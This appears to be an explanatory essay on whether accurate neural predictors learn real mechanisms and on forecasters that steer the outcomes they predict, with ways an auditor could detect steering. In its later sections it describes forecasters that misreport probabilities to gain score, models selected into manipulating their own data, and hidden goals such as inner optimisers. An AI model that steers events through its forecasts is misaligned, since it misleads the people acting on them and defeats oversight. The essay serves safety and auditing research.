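An auditor who looks inside a network for a goal can find only what the network learned in training. If Breiman is right that accuracy is linked to truth, a very accurate network should contain something close to the process that generated its data. Two experiments test that idea on transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. In the first, a network predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly but showed little sign of having learned the law of gravity. In the second, a much smaller network learned a form of addition, and researchers found a method in its weights that people can understand.

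### A network that predicted orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict where planets would be, but they could not say why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law about force,

$$F = G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also covers things that Kepler's ellipses leave out, such as the pull of one planet on another.

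Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained on orbits would stop at Kepler or get as far as Newton. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and turned each one into a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

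That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a planet moves only a little between observations. The published errors imply that guessing the planet will stay where it is would have an R² of about 0.998. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's error when predicting one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

### Testing for Newton's law

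Kepler's and Newton's methods give the same positions for these orbits, so testing a network on more orbits cannot show which method it resembles. Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learned new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies in a system determine how they will move. A network whose knowledge was organised around those quantities should need few examples to learn a new task that depends on them. It should also give similar answers for two systems in which those quantities are similar.

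The researchers made 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples labelled with a number calculated from the masses, positions and velocities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means they trained the finished network a little further on the new examples. Then they compared the copies' answers on other orbits with those of a simple model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly. The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

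The researchers next fine-tuned the network to estimate force, giving it the true values at 1% of the recorded positions of the eight planets in our solar system. Its estimates for the other positions were poor, although a simple method given the masses, positions and velocities did well with the same amount of data.

Finally, they fine-tuned the network to estimate the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They looked for a law in its estimates using symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of systems and got five different formulas.

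| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, which is striking because the researchers had made the task easy. They had given the network the true force at two moments in every test system, and within one system the force changes only with distance. When they ran the same search on estimates from the method that was given the masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law in all five samples.

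The strange formulas are probably not laws that the network was using. A program that searches for a short formula will return one even if the numbers follow no simple rule, and another sample of the same numbers may produce a different formula. The five results are better evidence that the estimates followed no single law. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample.

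They got a similar result when they trained a network on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses. They also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five simulated systems, with ten true force values per system, and had to estimate the remaining values. The instructions did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the estimates were poor, even though the models' training text surely included Newton's law. This was a small test, and newer models have since replaced all three.

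Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of Othello games, and the networks' top choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The network seemed to have learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict legal moves.

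### Replies to the orbit experiment

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. Such a network starts training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and this one never fully learned the order. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from the numbers the trained network used to represent it, they got an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot calculate distances, let alone forces.

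They then trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding random noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to handle small errors. They used linear probes to examine what these networks had learned. A linear probe estimates a quantity, such as force, from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, without changing the network. The results depended on how many past positions the network was given.

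| | Network sees 100 positions | Network sees 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² of probes for the shape of the ellipse | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| R² of probes for the force | About 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Prediction error | Lower | Higher |

A network with a long history can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. With only two positions it can't do that. A standard approximation shows what it has to do instead:

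$$\text{next position} \approx 2\times\text{current position} - \text{previous position} + a\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term, in which $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $a$ is the planet's acceleration, bends the path. The acceleration equals the force divided by the planet's mass, so to predict the next position from two earlier ones, a network needs something equivalent to the force.

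However, the force-based network had an easier problem to solve, because every system in this experiment had the same central mass. Vafa and colleagues had used stars whose masses varied tenfold, and two positions are not enough to work out the pull of a star of unknown mass.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes a network and so may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a linear probe, without changing the network's weights. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of one mass, and they found that the fine-tuned network had lost information about speed and distance but kept information about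 mass.

This is a serious objection to the solar-system test. It is weaker against the five force laws, because Vafa and colleagues searched for those after fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with stars of different masses. The probe also succeeded only partly. Its correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation, and the formula the researchers extracted from it combined the correct $1/r^2$ with a leftover term.

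A more basic problem is that the network may not use the force to predict positions, even when researchers can calculate it from the network's activity with a probe. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found that being able to read a physical quantity more accurately from their models of planets and pendulums did not automatically make long forecasts more reliable. However, their planetary network forecast orbits better when they also trained it to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit.

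Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernovae, and none predicted well. A probe of the best one estimated the energy with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, because the network learned to estimate the energy during the fine-tuning itself. An auditor who retrains a model to find out what it has learned could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

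The replies narrow the result but don't overturn it. Transformers can learn to represent forces under the right conditions, and the original network probably carried more information about force than its answers after fine-tuning suggested. But none of the replies shows that the original network used a law of gravity to predict orbits. Later papers such as *OraclePhys* (2026) still cite the experiment as evidence that a model can predict well even when it poorly represents the process behind its data.

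### A network that adds around a circle

In modular addition, the count starts again after reaching a limit, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add this way with the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, so that 55 + 71 is 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

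The network first memorised the training pairs, so it soon got all of them right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues studied the trained network's weights to find out how it added. The network treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. In the formulas below, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer, and $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number that the researchers call a frequency.

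1. The first layer converts $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. The middle layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. The last layer gives every possible answer $c$ a score, using a third identity:

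$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

4. The network does this for five frequencies at once ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, including zero. That happens when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which is exactly when $c$ is the right answer.

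A circle of five numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Take 3 + 4, which is 7, or 2 once the count starts again after 5. With $k = 1$, each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The identities in step 2 then give

$$\cos = (-0.809)(0.309) - (-0.588)(-0.951) = -0.809,$$
$$\sin = (-0.588)(0.309) + (-0.809)(-0.951) = 0.588.$$

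These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is two steps around the circle. The next table gives the score for each possible answer for $k = 1$, for $k = 2$ (where each step is 144°), and for the two together.

| Answer $c$ | Score with $k = 1$ | Score with $k = 2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

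Either frequency alone picks out the right answer, but adding the second widens the right answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. The extra frequencies matter much more on a circle of 113 numbers, where a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answers about 0.998. All five frequencies give the right answer their highest score, but the wrong answers that score nearly as high differ from one frequency to another.

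### How the researchers checked the method

Finding sines and cosines in a network doesn't prove that it uses them, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of the computation and measuring how the loss changed. The loss is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the computation had been slightly harmful.

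The researchers got a similar result one stage earlier, in the 512 units that feed the last layer. The method requires the last layer to use only ten patterns in their activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten patterns halved the loss. Deleting them and keeping everything else raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. In another test, the researchers replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

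This evidence is stronger than that from the orbit probes because the researchers changed the quantities they thought the network was using, and its answers changed as expected.

Knowing the method also let them trace how it had developed. They tested saved versions of the network from earlier in training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The method had grown steadily from about the 1,400th pass to the 9,400th, but test accuracy didn't reveal this because it barely improved over that period. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped.

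### How far full accounts reach

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had only about 227,000 parameters, and they warned that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that their measurements applied only to small networks on one task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, notes that the Fourier transforms (the mathematics behind the sines and cosines) are specific to modular addition.

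Larger models may not learn such a tidy algorithm. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules rather than a single algorithm.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research for AI safety, still describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of tracking a mechanism as it forms. Researchers usually have to understand the finished mechanism before they can look for it in earlier versions of the network, so they can't use the technique for early warning of a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet. They have full accounts only of small networks with narrow tasks, and partial accounts of the leading models of 2026.

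A computer can check all 12,769 of the addition network's answers in a moment, so an auditor would not need a full account of how it works. The orbit network has far too many possible inputs to check them all, and nobody has a full account of how it works.

### Where predicting and explaining blur

Anyone who has the orbit network's weights has its exact formula and can calculate every step. But the formula contains 109 million numbers, and nobody has found a shorter description that would let a person predict what the network will do. The addition network's formula was also completely known before anyone understood how the network worked. Nanda and colleagues then found a short description, a weighted sum of five cosines that accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

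*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats explanation as a matter of degree. Someone could predict where Mars will appear in the sky by drawing a smooth curve through its recorded positions. Kepler instead calculated the positions of Earth and Mars on their orbits, using a few adjustable numbers. According to the paper, his model showed greater understanding because it was so compact. On this view, Newton's law explains more than Kepler's ellipses, which explain more than the smooth curve.

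The orbit network and the addition network were both prediction-only models, and both did almost perfectly on cases they had not seen. Nobody could have told from their test scores that the addition network had learned a compact method while the orbit network, as far as the evidence goes, had learned a patchwork. Nobody knows exactly why they differed, but one likely reason is the number of symbols. Both networks started with symbols in no particular order, but the addition network had 113 of them and the orbit network had 7,000 for each coordinate. On a simpler task, Liu and colleagues found that cutting the number from 7,000 to 128 made it far easier for a network to learn the right order. Another likely reason is that modular addition has a short, exact solution, which weight decay favours because it needs smaller weights than memorising does.

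Even when a network learns a compact method, its accuracy does not show which one. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers solve modular addition with either of two algorithms, known as "Clock" and "Pizza". This is another case of Breiman's Rashomon effect, except that the models differ in their algorithms rather than their variables.

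Reading a mechanism shows how a model computes its output, which is one of the three things people may want from an explanation. It also explains the world if the mechanism matches the world. The addition network's method does match, but people could check this because they already knew the rules of addition. The networks that fitted ellipses match the shape of the orbits but not their cause. A full account of the Pittsburgh pneumonia networks would presumably have described the networks accurately while giving a dangerously wrong picture of asthma.

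### Whether accurate prediction requires a model of causes

Some researchers think a good enough predictor must learn causes, because one that hasn't will fail somewhere. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Everitt, proves a version of this claim. Any agent that can solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generated its data, whatever its training or design.

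The result depends heavily on the word "robustly". *General agents contain world models* (2025) summarises this as a requirement that the agent can adapt to a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts. In the other direction, the same paper proves that an agent that considers only the immediate outcome can choose perfectly without learning how likely each action is to lead to each later state.

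A looser version of the claim omits this condition, so that high accuracy alone is enough. The orbit experiment contradicts this version. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on each other, so every simulated orbit was an exact ellipse. A network that fitted ellipses perfectly would make no mistakes on such data, and learning about forces could not improve its score. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the networks that fitted ellipses were more accurate than the force-based one, because using a long history makes predictions less sensitive to noise. Real planets do pull on each other, and astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 because its pull had shifted Uranus slightly from its predicted position. Accurate prediction can therefore require knowledge of causes, but only if the data include cases where that knowledge improves the predictions.

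The orbit network's results don't contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, because its accuracy was measured on systems from the same simulator as its training data. Testing the theorem's condition would require changing how the systems behave. Suppose a planet is circling a star at a constant distance and the star's mass suddenly doubles. By Newton's law, the planet will swing in to a third of its former distance and then back out. A network that predicts by extending the planet's past path would still predict the old circle.

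The force-based network would get this wrong too. Its training systems all had the same central mass, so that mass is in effect built into its estimate of the acceleration. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will work in situations very unlike its training data. That may be true of a network that has learned how force depends on mass, but theirs could not have learned this from its training data.

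A model trained to predict can sometimes learn a law that holds in new conditions. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video models on objects such as a hanging lamp that swings when its support moves. The training did not reward obeying the laws of physics. One model learned a law that contains small corrections for wide swings, which accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos. A model trained only on computer-drawn lamps could also make the lamp in a real photograph swing in time with the equation of motion. But the paper also found that a model could reproduce the law and still fail to produce a swing from a single frame.

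The paper counts a law as learned if the model's predictions obey it in cases outside the training data, however the model represents it. By that standard, an auditor can test for causal knowledge without looking inside the network, but her tests cover only the changes she thinks to make.

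## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

Many predictions affect the events they are about, unlike the orbit network's, which could not move a planet. A forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy early, which pushes prices up. Doctors who followed the Pittsburgh pneumonia models would have sent home some patients who would previously have gone to intensive care. A model with this kind of influence could promote an outcome while appearing only to predict it. Steering, which means choosing a prediction for its effect rather than its truth, is the simplest form that a hidden goal in a predictor could take.

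### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast $p$ of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. If $p$ is below 0.6, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.40. If $p$ is 0.6 or more, many of them panic and the chance is 0.95. Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.95 are therefore both self-confirming, meaning that each is the true probability of a run once the newspaper publishes it.

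The newspaper measures accuracy by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If the forecast is $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the expected squared error is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first part, the forecast's inaccuracy, is zero for both self-confirming forecasts. The second part, noise, is largest when $q$ is 0.5. It is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 for the calm forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one, so the alarming forecast has about a fifth of the calm one's expected error. Even a forecast of 0.60, which understates the resulting risk by 35 percentage points, has an expected error of 0.17, lower than the calm forecast's.

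If the newspaper tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest error, it will tend to keep one that causes runs, even though it wanted only accuracy. If it gives 100 such banks a forecast of 0.95, about 95 will have runs, and if it gives them 0.40, about 40 will. The newspaper cannot tell from the forecasts that they cause the runs.

The record of past forecasts doesn't reveal it either, because both models are perfectly calibrated and the harmful one looks better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally how to find predictors that shape the data but whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

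Steering is even harder to detect when people use forecasts to choose between actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker has a 50% chance of a good result under one action and a 25% chance under another. She asks a forecaster about both and takes the one with the higher forecast. The forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance and correctly gives the second 25%, so she takes the second. The forecaster earns a better expected score this way than it would have with a correct forecast of 50% for the first action. Because she never takes the first action, the false forecast is never tested.

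### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. That guarantee normally depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

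Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out what happens without that assumption. In their own version of the bank run, depositors respond smoothly to the forecast, and the true chance of a run is

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The self-confirming forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The lowest and highest have the same expected squared error, 0.09. A forecaster can do better than either by forecasting 1, that a run is certain, which makes the true chance of a run 0.946 and the expected squared error 0.054.

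The slope of the expected error shows why:

$$\frac{d(\text{error})}{dp} = 2\,(p-f(p)) + f'(p)\,(1-2p).$$

Here $f'(p)$ is how strongly the true chance responds to a small change in the forecast. The first term moves the forecast towards the true chance. The second moves it in whichever direction pushes the true chance away from 50–50, where the outcome is hardest to predict. At $p = 0.9$ the first term is zero and the second is about −0.51, so the error falls if the forecaster raises the forecast slightly above 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the response is smooth, a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 is almost never self-confirming.

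A forecaster that exaggerates in this way leaves evidence in its record, because it forecasts runs as certain and about 5% of the banks survive. But an honest, overconfident forecaster would leave the same evidence. The newspaper example is a special case in which steering leaves no evidence at all, because the response is flat.

Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules make the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a self-confirming one. If there are several self-confirming forecasts, either the highest or the lowest scores best, so the forecaster has a reason to prefer one outcome even when honest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee even that degree of honesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation,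 within a model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits.

### Learning and steering

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this subject its name and much of its mathematics. It calls a model performatively stable if the model is the best fit to the outcomes its own use produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible error once its own influence is counted. In the newspaper example, 0.40 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

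Developers usually deal with changing conditions by retraining. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, records how often runs follow, refits the model to those records and repeats. If the first forecast is 0.50, runs follow 40% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.40 and stays there. If the first forecast is 0.70, the next is 0.95 and stays there. The starting forecast determines which value the model settles on, and the lower error at 0.95 has no effect. A model can therefore cause runs without steering. *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), treats learning and steering as two separate mechanisms by which a predictor can reach low error.

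Training on a fixed set of past records involves only learning, because the model's predictions cannot change the recorded outcomes. If a bank failed ten years ago, the record shows a failure whatever the model now predicts, so $f'(p)$ is zero and the steering term in the equation disappears. Training adjusts the model only towards what happened, even if an earlier forecaster helped to cause the failure. A prediction-only model, one trained solely to match recorded outcomes, therefore gets no reward for what its answers bring about.

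Releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one with the lowest error on the events that follow rewards versions that steer events toward their own forecasts, because each version is judged on outcomes it helped to produce. Retraining one model on the new records also uses data collected after release, but it doesn't make versions compete in this way.

Most research on performative prediction has a different aim, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. Even that performance is hard to check. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) considers an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and the wider population. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while everyone else makes them false, so the app's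 own records are misleading.

### Learners that shifted their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning algorithms gain reward by changing their own data. They built very small problems in which manipulative behaviour was easy to tell apart from intended behaviour.

In the first, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The model can therefore accept a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later.

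Models trained only by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the current error, almost never gave the manipulative prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. With large populations, the surviving models often gave the manipulative prediction. The researchers had not changed the measure of error, but copies that happened to make their later predictions easier scored better, so the selection step kept them.

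The second problem was a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current move but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. The researchers rewarded the agent only for the current move, so it should always have defected. It did so when trained with a basic learning method, but as before, adding population-based training often reversed the result.

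A second learning method, Q-learning, failed even without selection between copies. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It learns the average reward for each action, and because it usually repeats its last move, most of its experience comes from the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table. That lowers its estimate for defecting and raises its estimate for cooperating. Sometimes the two estimates end up about equal, and the agent keeps cooperating. Rewarding a system only for immediate results evidently does not reliably keep it short-sighted.

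Another experiment in the paper simulated a news site. A small network predicted which type of article each visitor would click, and the site used the prediction to choose which article to show. By design, seeing an article increased a visitor's interest in similar ones, and visitors who disliked what they saw came back less often. In 20 trials with 20 networks each, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it changed the visitors' interests faster and further. It also drove some types of visitor away faster, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps.

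The simulation guaranteed that visitors would change even without population-based training. The evidence of steering is that networks selected by population-based training changed visitors more than equally accurate networks trained without it. This held only above 60% accuracy. Below that, selection was associated with less change, so a test on a weak model could miss steering that appears in a stronger one.

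Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the reward for manipulation by moving the networks between copies of the environment, so that what one network gained by manipulating went to another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests but did not work on the news site.

Hudson ran a different kind of experiment, in which training directly rewarded steering. The models forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the forecasts to choose one. The models became more accurate about the chosen action because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

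Hudson then removed the reward for steering from models that had already learned to steer, in effect training them as if on historical data. Steering declined, and it declined faster and further when the same model made two forecasts and each one's score was reduced by the other's. A predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so the gain cancels out and only accuracy counts. The experiments used toy environments, and nobody knows how well the method would work on large models.

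### What an auditor could vary

Since calibration can't reveal steering, an auditor has to intervene between forecast and outcome. She could have the newspaper publish a random half of its forecasts and withhold the rest. Suppose each bank has a 40% chance of a run when nothing is published, and the model forecasts a 95% chance for every bank. About 95% of the banks with published forecasts will have runs, compared with about 40% of the others. With 15 banks in each group, a gap that large would usually be obvious. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 banks in each group. The experiment would be hard to justify with real banks, but a company could run it on forecasts of its own sales.

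This shows that publishing the forecast causes runs, but not why the model's forecast was 0.95, since retraining from an unlucky starting point would have led to the same number. If the model is a language model, the auditor can investigate the reason by telling it in some trials that its forecast will be published and in others that it won't, then comparing the forecasts.

She also needs cases in which the more predictable outcome is the harmless one. Suppose depositors at a second bank are already nervous. The chance of a run is 0.60 if they see no forecast or a forecast of 0.6 or more, but a published forecast below 0.6 reassures them and cuts the chance to 0.05. The table shows what three models would forecast for the two banks.

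| Model | Calm bank, secret | Calm bank, published | Nervous bank, secret | Nervous bank, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Steers towards predictable outcomes | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Steers towards runs | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Every forecast in the table is correct, and the two models' secret forecasts are identical. The models can be told apart only by comparing their published forecasts across both banks. The second model prevents runs at the nervous bank, so steering is not always harmful, though depositors might still object to being steered.

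In practice, the auditor would need many banks of both kinds, not just two, because a model that settles on one self-confirming forecast by accident will sometimes match the pattern of a steering model. The test also assumes that the model treats her description as true. A model that treats every question as a test, or every forecast as public, would give the same answer in both conditions.

The auditor's other source of evidence is the training record, which would be checked for any point where outcomes that followed a model's own published forecasts helped decide which version was kept. Krueger and colleagues' results show that checking the error measure isn't enough, because it was identical with and without the selection step. Early stages of training matter too, since Hudson's models kept steering outcomes after the reward for it had ended. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI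 Predictor* (2026), which proposes a predictor meant to have no goals, rules out even choosing between saved versions of the model by their error after release.

### Language models as forecasters

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. People now act on forecasts from language models. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because some customers use it in trading decisions.

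Whether such systems are rewarded for steering depends on how developers train and select them. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training language-model forecasters by reinforcement learning, with rewards calculated by a proper scoring rule. Reinforcement learning often rewards a system for its effects on the world, but a forecast can't affect events that are already over, so training on past events gives no more reward for steering than ordinary fitting does. If the system learns from questions about events that haven't happened yet, and people can see and act on its answers, it could be rewarded for steering.

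Developers still have a good reason to prefer open questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that tests on past events are hard to trust because later information can leak into them in many ways. Open questions avoid much of this leakage, which makes them a fairer test of accuracy, but a forecast might influence the answer. That influence is probably tiny at present. For example, one of the Metaculus questions was whether an American state would restrict data centres, and an entry in a forecasting contest is unlikely to change that. A forecast that moves a large fund's money could have more effect on the outcome.

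No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine whether language-model forecasters steer outcomes. An auditor could easily run a first version by asking the same model the same question twice and changing only the description of who will see the answer.

### Goals that training does not reward

Training on past data neither rewards nor penalises steering. A network might learn to report its best estimate of the probability, or to report whichever number will have the lowest expected error once people have reacted to it. These two rules always give the same answer on past records, because nobody's reaction can change what has already happened. Like the four thermometer formulas, they differ only when conditions change. At the calm bank, the first gives 0.40 and the second gives 0.95.

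Hudson lists this kind of generalisation as one way steering could arise without anyone rewarding it. Another is an inner optimiser, an idea Hudson takes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, *Risks from learned optimization in advanced machine learning systems*. Training is a search for weights that produce low error. The network it finds might also search when it runs, comparing possible answers and choosing the one that best serves some aim. That aim only needs to have produced accurate answers during training, so it could be quite different from accuracy.

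The third route does not require the predictor to have an aim. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in its training data, and a prompt as evidence about the world the text comes from. The model infers what probably produced the prompt and predicts what would come next. The paper's example is a prompt stating that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

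Suppose someone prompts such a model with the heading of an extremely good bank forecast dated 2035. The model may infer that an AI system wrote the forecast. If it also expects such systems to steer outcomes, the most accurate continuation is a forecast written to steer, and a newspaper that prints it will cause the run. The model is only imitating an author with that goal, but the effect on the bank is the same. Hubinger and colleagues consider this problem potentially fatal when models are very capable, especially because users may not realise that the model is predicting another AI. Their main remedy is to write prompts that make a human author more likely.

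Their argument assumes that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) offers indirect evidence by testing whether models do extra work at one word to help with later words. Small models such as GPT-2 did very little of this, but larger ones did a noticeable amount. This doesn't show steering, because a model can prepare for text that is coming anyway without choosing text that will be easy to continue. But it does suggest that a model's behaviour at one size is a poor guide to behaviour at larger sizes.

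### What each side expects an audit to find

Sceptics reply that training a model only to predict doesn't select for goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that a model can forecast the effects of its own answers without optimising for them, much as a doctor can predict a patient's death without wanting it. On this view, people should take care in deciding which forecasts to publish, because forecasts influence events, but that influence doesn't by itself give the predictor a reason to pursue anything. A sceptic can add that the steering rule is more complicated than the honest one, because a network that used it would have to work out how people will react to its answer. That takes extra computation and doesn't improve its accuracy on past records.

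Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They think prediction is the easiest objective they know of to get a network to adopt as its aim, because it is so simple. But they warn that a model known only to have been trained to predict could behave in any way at all under new conditions. The sceptics' argument shows that training gives steering no advantage, but not which of two rules a network has learned when both fit the data equally well.

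If an auditor ran the two-bank test on a large model trained only on past data, sceptics would expect some published forecasts to differ from the secret ones, because publication can change the true probability. When either of two forecasts would come true if published, they would expect the choice to depend on accidents such as the wording of the question, with no general preference for the more predictable outcome. They would expect to find estimates of what will happen inside the network, but no step that compares possible forecasts by their results.

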